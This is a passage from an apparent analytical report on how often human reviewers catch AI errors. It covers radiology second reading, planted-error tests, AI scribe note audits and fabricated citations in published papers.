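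A first reader, either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI, marked suspicious areas. A second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the marks and could accept them, reject them or add others. Four radiologists each served as second reader for all 220 women. For each case, one random draw determined whether the first reader was human or AI, and another determined whether the second reader knew which. The researchers counted each breast separately, which gave 1,760 readings.

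The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of those, an escape fraction of 62%. The same cancer could appear in up to four readings, so there were fewer than 52 different cancers. Second readers did somewhat better with false alarms, correcting 193 of 394, or 49%. Both percentages combine errors by the AI with errors by radiologists.

Second readers' correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they knew who had read first. These percentages appear to be shares of all examinations, including the many in which the first reader had made no error, because they match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 examinations each. Second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors in total, a catch rate of 48%. The increase suggests that disclosure helps, but the two lower percentages are not catch rates and are therefore unsuitable for the residual-rate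 formula.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, gives a similar percentage. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among those in which it was wrong.

### Why accuracy was lower with AI first

Second readers in Strasbourg corrected errors more readily when they came from the AI than from a radiologist. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first. However, the final decision was right in 80.8% of readings when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did.

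The second readers had more errors to correct when the AI read first. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The AI was wrong in 26% of readings, which the second readers reduced to 19%. Radiologists reading first were wrong in 15.5%, and the rate after the second reading was still 15%. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's table lists 394 false alarms by first readers, while the stated specificities imply only about 306.

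Sossavi and colleagues think the second readers were sceptical of the AI because they knew its weaknesses. Before the experiment, the readers received a summary of its performance and common failures. But the AI's false alarms may also have been easier to reject. Two experts who examined them afterwards found that 11% marked macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) and another 8% marked tissue with no visible abnormality. The statistical model adjusted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how plausible the mistake looked.

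*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an experiment that supports the second explanation. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that the content of an error can matter more than its source.

If the second readers were sceptical of the AI, their scepticism also led them to miss cancers. In 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had correctly marked. Sensitivity after the second reading was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist read first. Without those 13 dismissals, sensitivity would have been about 92% when the AI read first.

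### How the kind of error affects the catch rate

Second readers in Strasbourg rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms over macrocalcifications, 46% of those over microcalcifications, which are finer deposits, and 21% of those over benign masses. With the same AI and radiologists, a test using only false alarms over macrocalcifications would have given a catch rate three times as high as one using only false alarms over benign masses.

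Reviewers seem to have particular trouble with omissions. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. In Shen and colleagues' test, trainee radiologists caught just over half of all planted errors but only 25% to 50% of the critical omissions.

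How an error is presented also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI improved their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of them the physician gave up the correct answer.

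These reversals were much more common when the physician thought a cited source supported the AI. Physicians who thought no source supported it kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. Part of this difference may arise because physicians who already find the AI's answer convincing read its sources more generously. Even so, a planted error without a citation is probably a poor test of how people review an AI that provides citations.

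Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on lawyers, although the materials exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, using types of error found in real court filings, and tested AI checkers rather than people. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, found 84.4% of the errors, but only about four in ten of its warnings were right, judging from its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms. Researchers could give lawyers the same excerpts and measure what share of the errors they find and what share of their warnings are right.

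### From a catch rate to a residual rate

An organisation can use the AI's error rate before review and the share of planted errors its reviewers catch to estimate how many signed outputs still contain an AI error. This estimate is reliable only if reviewers would catch the AI's real errors as often as the planted ones.

Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error, with misspelled drug names in 2% and missing warnings in 3%. Reviewers catch 80% of the misspellings but only 20% of the missing warnings. The share of signed drafts with an escaped error is then

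2% × 0.2 + 3% × 0.8 = 2.8%

An experimenter who planted only misspellings would find that reviewers caught 80% of them and would predict a residual error rate of 5% × 0.2, or 1%, which is little more than a third of the true rate. Misspellings are tempting to plant because they are quick to write and everyone agrees they are errors.

The general solution is to measure each kind of error separately. If pₖ is the share of drafts with an error of kind k, and cₖ is the catch rate for that kind, then the share with an escaped error is

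Σ pₖ(1 − cₖ)

provided that no draft has more than one error. Finding each pₖ takes a sample of real drafts that someone has checked against ground truth. Planted errors therefore reduce the amount of auditing an organisation needs but don't replace it. An experimenter also can't plant a kind of error that nobody knows the AI makes, and reviewers are probably worst at catching those.

### Rare errors

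Errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in routine work. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

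*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them were offered ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of six written cases. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for physicians offered unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the first group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. This probably overstates how often they caught the errors, because physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT couldn't be misled by it. Consulting it was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% did so.

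In the most extreme experiment, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and 0% for the last ten. In the last ten, 58% of participants' answers were correct. This is also the catch rate, because the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers.

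| Task | Outputs with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 25–35% |
| Mammogram ratings | 12 of 40 | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Radiology reports | 50 of 100 | 52–94%, depending on experience |
| Diagnoses of written cases | 3 of 6 | About 62% (estimated) |
| Heart sounds, last ten recordings | 10 of 10 | 58% |

Shen and colleagues' AI found 117 genuine errors in 800 unaltered emergency reports, or about 15 per 100, while their test for radiologists contained 64 per 100. The table can't show how error frequency affects the catch rate, because the tasks, reviewers and errors all differ. Measuring that effect requires an experiment in which the same errors appear at different frequencies.

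Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a similar test with mammograms. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their normal work.

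The two settings differed in more than frequency, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. For estimating a residual rate, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. An estimate based on the laboratory session would have put missed cancers at less than half the number in routine work.

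The 30% is not a typical miss rate for screening. It is based on 50 cancers, so its confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%, and a radiologist had originally cleared some of the planted mammograms. The ratio between the two rates doesn't apply to other tasks either. Multiplying the miss rate by 2.5 for the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty replies would give an escape fraction above 100%.

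Biro and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own simulation, where physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Vigilance could fall further in a real inbox with fewer faulty drafts.

Frequent errors don't guarantee vigilance, though. Only six of Schlicker and colleagues' 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Being told that the AI was 96% accurate may have influenced them more than what they heard, much as a false error rate made Lijo's AI reviewer check less. Half the participants had to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion, a common proposal for keeping reviewers alert. They caught 52% of the errors in the last ten recordings, while those who saw the suggestion first caught 65%. The last recordings also came with a display from a different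 heart sound, so confusion about the images may have lowered both figures.

### Planting errors in live work

Blind insertion, in which reviewers meet planted errors during their normal work without knowing which items are tests, avoids most of the problems of a simulation. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make it part of routine quality audits. In their study, the radiologists agreed in writing to take part, and the hospital's ethics board approved the plan. The researchers gave each test mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and record number. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and the researchers kept every test case out of the official records. Missing a cancer in a test case could not harm a patient. The drawback was the time each radiologist spent reading about seven extra mammograms.

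Planting cases from made-up patients would be harder with AI-drafted replies to patients. Radiologists in a screening programme rarely know the women whose images they read, but a family doctor might notice an unfamiliar name in the inbox. A clinic could instead plant a wrong dose in a reply to a real patient and have software hold the signed reply until someone restored the right dose. If the hold failed, the patient would receive a dangerous error that the clinic had planted. Even if it worked, the patient would wait longer for an answer. An ethics board would probably not accept those risks when researchers could learn much of the same from a simulation.

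Blind insertion works better where the reviewer never deals with the patient. An insurer could add fictitious requests with wrong AI recommendations to a medical director's queue and delete the decisions afterwards. The same approach could work for AI-drafted radiology reports, by pairing old images that have a known diagnosis with a draft that omits it.

Planted errors also have to be rare, so testing is slow. Suppose 3% of an AI's drafts contain an error. Planting one more error in every 200 drafts would raise the rate to about 3.5%, which reviewers are unlikely to notice, but planting 100 errors would take 20,000 drafts. If reviewers caught 70 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 60% to 79%. Planting errors ten times as often would be faster, but it would make the AI seem much less reliable to reviewers than it really is.

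Reviewers who know they are being tested may become more careful. If the testing is permanent, the measured catch rate still describes the department's normal work, but if it stops after a month, the rate may not. Planting errors also does not necessarily make people better at finding real ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added test cases to simulated breast screening in two laboratory experiments. In the first, the test cases changed how readily participants reported a tumour, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that participants became better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

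## Signed clinical notes checked against recordings

A recording of a consultation lets researchers find real errors an AI made in everyday work, without planting any. Ambient AI scribes need this audio to draft notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a microphone picks up the conversation and speech recognition software turns it into a transcript that labels each speaker. A large language model then drafts the note, sometimes also using the patient's existing record, and the clinician edits the draft and signs it.

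An auditor can compare both the AI draft and the signed note with the recording. Suppose a patient says she stopped taking a blood pressure drug last month, but her signed note lists it as current. If the draft also listed it as current, an AI error escaped review, and the transcript shows whether the error came from the speech recognition software or the language model. If the draft was right, the clinician introduced the error while editing.

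### An audit of dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports an audit of this kind, done before generative AI reached clinics. It covered 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health systems had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers transcribed the audio again and compared all three versions with the new transcript.

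The researchers called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care. One doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

| Version of the note | Errors of any kind | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
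|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

O'Kane and colleagues summarise this study as showing that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Their summary leaves out the transcriptionists, who removed 427 of the 468 clinically significant errors (91%). The doctors then removed 20 of the remaining 41 (49%). An AI scribe usually sends its draft straight to the clinician, so the doctors' rate is more relevant to AI scribes. If the doctors had removed the same share of the original 468 errors, about 240 would have remained in the signed notes instead of 21.

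Doctors might have done better with the raw drafts, because the transcriptionists had presumably already fixed the easiest errors. The 49% is also a net figure, since a doctor who corrected one error and introduced another would leave the total unchanged. With only 41 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 64%.

Some doctors seem to have signed without reading closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a marked gap for the doctor to fill, and 16 of the signed notes still contained one. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

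Even with a recording, people disagree about what counts as an error. When two annotators checked the same 33 notes, they both identified 171 of the 329 errors, though most of the others were minor changes to ordinary English words. The students who transcribed the audio again could also refer to the transcriptionist's version. They may have repeated some of its mishearings, which would make the later versions look more accurate than they were.

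### Audits of AI scribes stop at the draft

Researchers have repeated the first stage of this audit for generative scribes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* reports 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts that two commercial products wrote from simulated consultations. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Fox and colleagues also audited only unsigned drafts. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the draft included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

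No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have independently checked signed notes from AI scribes against recordings. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies published up to February 2025. Only three included drafts that someone had edited, and systematic checks of accuracy or safety in routine care were rare. Larger studies have measured other things. A randomised trial described by Fox and colleagues, with 48,349 visits in the groups using scribes, relied on surveys to learn about errors. A comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits, described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, reported scores for note quality.

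Generative scribes are harder to audit than dictation software. A checker can compare a dictated note with the doctor's dictation word by word, but a scribe's note should leave out much of the conversation, so the checker has to decide whether a missing detail mattered. Omissions made up 23% of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, and between 54% and 86% in the audits they compared it with. They argue that differences in reviewing standards alone could produce gaps this large.

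An audit of signed notes is still feasible. Independent clinicians could list the important facts from each recording before seeing either version of the note, then check the draft and the signed note against the list to calculate the escape fraction. As with radiology reports, estimating the residual rate precisely would take at least several hundred randomly chosen notes.

### Drafts rated by the physicians who signed them

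Health systems have mostly asked the people who use the scribes to judge the drafts. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try a scribe in July and August 2024 and used it for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' ratings of 356 of their own drafts. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

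| Type of error | Drafts affected | Severity 1–3 | Severity 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination (something nobody said) | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said but misattributed or wrongly included) | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Some drafts had more than one error, and 19 of the 356 (5.3%) had at least one with a severity of 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Two thirds of the drafts received a perfect score.

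Other organisations relied on similar ratings. In a Hawaii pilot, clinicians used a scribe for more than 25,600 notes and rated 494 of them, giving 87% of those one of the top two scores for accuracy (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, ran a pilot covering 63,000 visits. Users rated the draft for 14% of visits, and 78% of those ratings were four or five stars out of five (Greene, *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*).

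Ratings like these can't measure how many errors escape review, because signers can't report errors they didn't notice. Suppose a physician tells a patient to stop taking metformin, a diabetes drug, but the draft says to continue it. If she overlooks the mistake, she will sign the note and rate the draft as accurate. An estimate of the raw error rate that includes her rating will probably be too low. To notice an omission, a physician has to remember what was said, and at Davis the median time between the visit and the rating was about four hours.

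Careless review can also make a scribe look accurate when physicians report the errors themselves. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. Asked how often they corrected the notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of them, and 16% said a tenth or fewer. The GPs who corrected few notes may have had accurate drafts, or they may have missed errors that their colleagues would have fixed. If a clinic's physicians gradually stopped reading their drafts, they would report fewer errors and the scribe would seem to be improving.

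### The share of text that clinicians edit

Software can measure editing without surveying clinicians. At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In Hawaii, clinicians reported that 21.1% of the drafts they rated needed no editing.

The share of words clinicians change is not a catch rate, because it doesn't measure how many errors the drafts contained or how many the clinicians corrected. A clinician may fix a dangerous error by adding the word "not", or rewrite a paragraph without fixing any errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, but changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family physicians changed only 8%, although they gave some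 drafts less than half marks.

Across all specialties, 68% of the rated drafts had a perfect score, but only 15% of the notes with editing data went unedited. If the two samples were comparable, physicians edited at least half of all drafts without finding an error.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, why they edit AI-drafted notes. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 wanted a more professional or concise note. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, to protect themselves legally in case the diagnosis turns out differently. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note records enough weeks of physical therapy for the insurer to approve an operation.

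*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, also from Irvine, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes. About 40% of the edited passages involved tests, procedures or other orders, and 27% involved medication. Many changes added detail, such as turning "epilepsy" into "refractory focal epilepsy", and did not necessarily correct an error. The researchers included only notes that clinicians had edited and did not use recordings, so the comparison can't show what the clinicians missed.

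Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. This could be useful, but the number of unedited notes would also rise if the scribe became more accurate. Someone would have to check a sample of the unedited notes against recordings to find out which had happened.

### What a recording can't settle

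Clinicians learn things during a visit that nobody says aloud. Andrews, a clinician quoted by TechTarget, gives body language and hesitation as examples of what scribes leave out. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* notes that clinicians do not always voice important reasoning. If a doctor adds to the draft that the patient looked pale, an auditor with only the audio can't tell whether this is true. If the audit counted every addition missing from the recording as an error, careful doctors would look worse than those who signed the draft unchanged. The auditor would need to ask the doctor soon after the visit, or check other evidence such as test results.

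The recording may also contain a speaker's mistake. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five consultations in English and Spanish. The interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes, ten with the patient's words and ten with the doctor's. One AI scribe passed on 11 of the 20 (55%), eight with the patient's words but only three with the doctor's. The other passed on 12 (60%), all ten with the patient's words but only two with the doctor's.

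In one scene, the patient's caregiver said in Spanish that the boy's throat itched, but the interpreter said it was burning, and both notes recorded a burning sensation. A checker who understood only English would have marked both notes correct. The recording included the original Spanish, so a bilingual checker could have found the mistake, though it is debatable whether it counts as the AI's error.

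In another scene, the doctor recommended two painkiller tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, as the doctor had said, but a real patient would have gone home with the wrong instructions. Checking either note against the doctor's words would not have revealed the interpreter's error.

An automatic transcript is a weaker standard than the audio because it can contain the scribe's transcription errors. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test in which an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. An auditor who had only that transcript would accept a note that said ten minutes. Kaiser Permanente's scribe produces a transcript, but the organisation doesn't keep the audio.

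### Errors copied into later records

Once a clinician signs a note, other people and programs reuse it. Sorin and Klang give the example of a note that omits a patient's shortness of breath, so the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. They call for studies that follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. These studies would record whether anyone corrected the errors and whether the errors affected care.

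*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested one of these steps. The researchers took hospital records that predate AI-written notes and inserted possible diagnoses that the records did not support. When language models summarised the altered records, some of these diagnoses appeared in the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found that the inserted diagnosis had carried over in ten, each time as a possibility. However, the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be unsupported. The experiment shows that such errors can spread, but because the researchers inserted them deliberately, it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

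Zhou and colleagues searched later records for the words missing from signed notes and found no evidence that the omissions had persisted, though only three of the missing words were clinically significant.

Copying also makes errors harder to count. If one wrong dose appears in a signed note, a referral and two later notes, an auditor who samples documents separately could count it as four escaped errors. To avoid this, the auditor must trace each error to the note where it first appeared. AI scribes that use the existing record make this harder because they can put an old error into a new draft. The recording of the new visit would show only that nobody mentioned the wrong dose. To check whether AI introduced the error, the auditor would need the earlier visit's draft and recording, but in the Hawaii pilot the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days.

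## Fabricated citations in published papers and court filings

AI models sometimes cite articles or court cases that do not exist, with plausible titles and often the names of real authors. These invented references are much easier to find than errors in clinical notes, which take a recording and someone to judge whether a missing detail mattered. Software can look up every reference in a database, and people rarely disagree about whether an article exists. Published papers also remain available, whereas clinics delete recordings, so researchers can check a whole literature years later instead of a sample.

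An invented reference in a published journal article has passed two checks, because the authors approved the text when they submitted it and the journal's reviewers and editors then accepted it. Counting these references therefore gives a residual error rate directly.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in The Lancet, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces at length. The audit had five steps:

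1. The researchers collected the papers that PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, had made available under open access between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These 2,471,758 papers contained 125.6 million references.
2. They kept the 97.1 million references (77%) that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one particular article.
3. Software retrieved the article behind each identifier and flagged the reference if the details did not match.
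4. More software removed errors in text extraction, and an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out loosely worded titles. One reference, for example, had shortened "intellectual disabilities" to "ID" in the title of a real article.
5. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated if no database had it, and as an ordinary error if it existed under a different identifier.

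Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from early 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level. The widely quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which grew from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

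Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 246 had three or more. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

The denominator includes every paper, whether or not its authors used AI. If a fifth of authors in early 2026 used AI to find references and were responsible for all the fabrications, the rate among their papers would be about one in 55.

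Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of these papers by February, and Topaz gave ThePrint (2026) a figure of 98.4%. By that figure, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 papers, so an error rate estimated from corrections and retractions would have been about sixty times too low. Some of the papers had been out for only a few weeks, but many were from 2024 and 2025.

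### Precision and missed fabrications

Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries. Based on their verdicts, the software's precision, meaning the share of its findings that are correct, was 91%. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 3,680 of the 4,046 references were fabricated and about 365 were false alarms.

The false alarms could also make the increase look smaller than it was. If they were spread evenly over all the papers, they would come to about 1.5 per 10,000, more than a third of the 2023 rate but only a small part of the rate in late 2025. After subtracting them, the rate of fabricated references would have risen about twentyfold.

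Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications the software missed, because it depends only on the references that the software flagged. If the papers contained 4,000 fabricated references and the software found 3,680 of them, it would have missed 320. If the papers contained 40,000, it would have missed more than 36,000, but its precision would still be 91%. The share of fabrications that a checker finds is called its recall, which Topaz and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure.

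In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) measured both for five publicly available checkers. They used 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which were invented or had other problems, such as the wrong authors.

| Checker | Bad references found (of 33) | Bad references missed | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
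| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker and HalluCiteChecker had the same precision, but one missed a single bad reference and the other missed 15.

Precision would be far lower on ordinary papers, where bad references are much rarer than in this test. RefChecker flagged about half of the good references, so it would raise about 25 false alarms in a paper with 50 references, all good. An audit of 97.1 million references therefore needs strict filters, and each filter that removes false alarms may also remove some real fabrications.

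Hand-checking the references the software passed would be a slow way to measure recall. The audit found about one fabrication per 24,000 references. By the rule of three, researchers would need to check about 72,000 passed references, and find no fabrications, to show that missed fabrications were no more common than the ones already found. They could measure recall much faster by planting a few hundred invented references among real ones and counting how many the software flags.

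The audit also excluded 28.5 million references because they had no PubMed identifier. Most were to websites, books and reports, but an invented article has no identifier of its own either. The audit could include one only if the AI, the author or the publisher's software had attached another article's identifier to it. The exclusion may therefore have removed many of the fabrications. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article made this argument and pointed to a materials science paper outside the audit's scope. At least nine of that paper's references appear to be invented, with supposed authors including "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

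### The rate before AI

People also produce false references, either by mistake or deliberately. Reviews cited by CIDRAP found that about one in four references in medical journals contains some kind of error, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) notes that such mistakes make invented references harder to identify. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source of fabricated references.

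Many papers published in 2023 were written before ChatGPT was widely used, so the Lancet audit's 2023 rate is a rough baseline for the error rate before AI tools spread. Subtracting it from the early 2026 rate leaves about nine in ten of that period's affected papers. Paper mills or changes in what PubMed Central indexes could account for some of those.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

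Their software searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1%. An AI model then removed items that were not academic references, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a search of Google Scholar reduced the number further. The researchers did not treat the remaining references as fabrications, because many were real works that the databases lacked. Instead, they compared the share of unmatched references in each month with the share before AI tools spread. In simplified form,

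estimated share of hallucinated references = unmatched share now − unmatched share before AI

If 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.3% are unmatched now, the method estimates that 0.3% of current references are invented. It doesn't identify which references those are.

| Archive | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
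| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in the four archives for all of 2025. They call this conservative because they looked only for titles that do not exist, so they would miss a real title with invented authors. However, their data ended in August, and they assumed that the trend continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and scaled up the result.

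The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying the same. If authors have begun citing more works that the databases lack, the share of unmatched references would rise even without hallucinations. If software now helps authors format their references, ordinary errors would fall and the estimate would miss some hallucinations. Still, the evidence points to AI as a main cause. Hallucinated references were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more of those signs.

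Both studies found the steepest rise from mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the months between submitting a paper and publishing it. Publication time cannot explain the same delay on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest the rise came with newer AI tools that search the web and produce citations automatically.

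The two studies' estimates of how many references are invented differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in a single month is twice the number that the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The invented references found by the Lancet audit made up about 0.01% of all references in late 2025, compared with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27%. The excluded references could explain the gap if a little over 1% of them were invented. Some of the excess in unmatched references may also have causes other than AI. Hand-checking a random sample of references without identifiers, from before and after 2023, would help show which estimate is more accurate.

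Looking up citations may become less reliable because AI-invented references are getting into the databases used to check them. When several papers cite the same invented article, Google Scholar can list it as a separate entry. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it, so their method would accept some invented titles that several papers had cited. They found that entries known only from other papers' reference lists have multiplied since 2024.

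### How many survive peer review

Zhao and colleagues also came close to measuring an escape fraction for peer review. They took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found the version of each that a journal later published. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still in the published papers.

The researchers followed the same references through review, so they could see some of the errors that disappeared, which wasn't possible in the Lancet audit. But reviewers may have caught fewer than the missing 14.7%, because authors may have noticed some mistakes themselves or deleted the paragraphs containing them for other reasons.

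Two other features of the comparison could make review look worse than it is. It covers only preprints that journals published, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected, perhaps partly because of their references. Also, some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, which nobody would have a reason to delete. If a quarter of the references in the calculation were real and all of them stayed, about 80% of the invented ones would have remained.

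Even 80% would be higher than the two thirds of faulty replies that physicians missed in the patient-message simulation. But the tasks differ, because a physician who approves a reply is supposed to check its medical content, while journals have not usually expected reviewers to look up every reference.

Moderators at arXiv decide whether a submission is suitable to post. Zhao and colleagues found that 30,981 rejected manuscripts contained hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted. The moderators were not auditing reference lists, so they probably rejected most of the rejected manuscripts that contained them for other faults.

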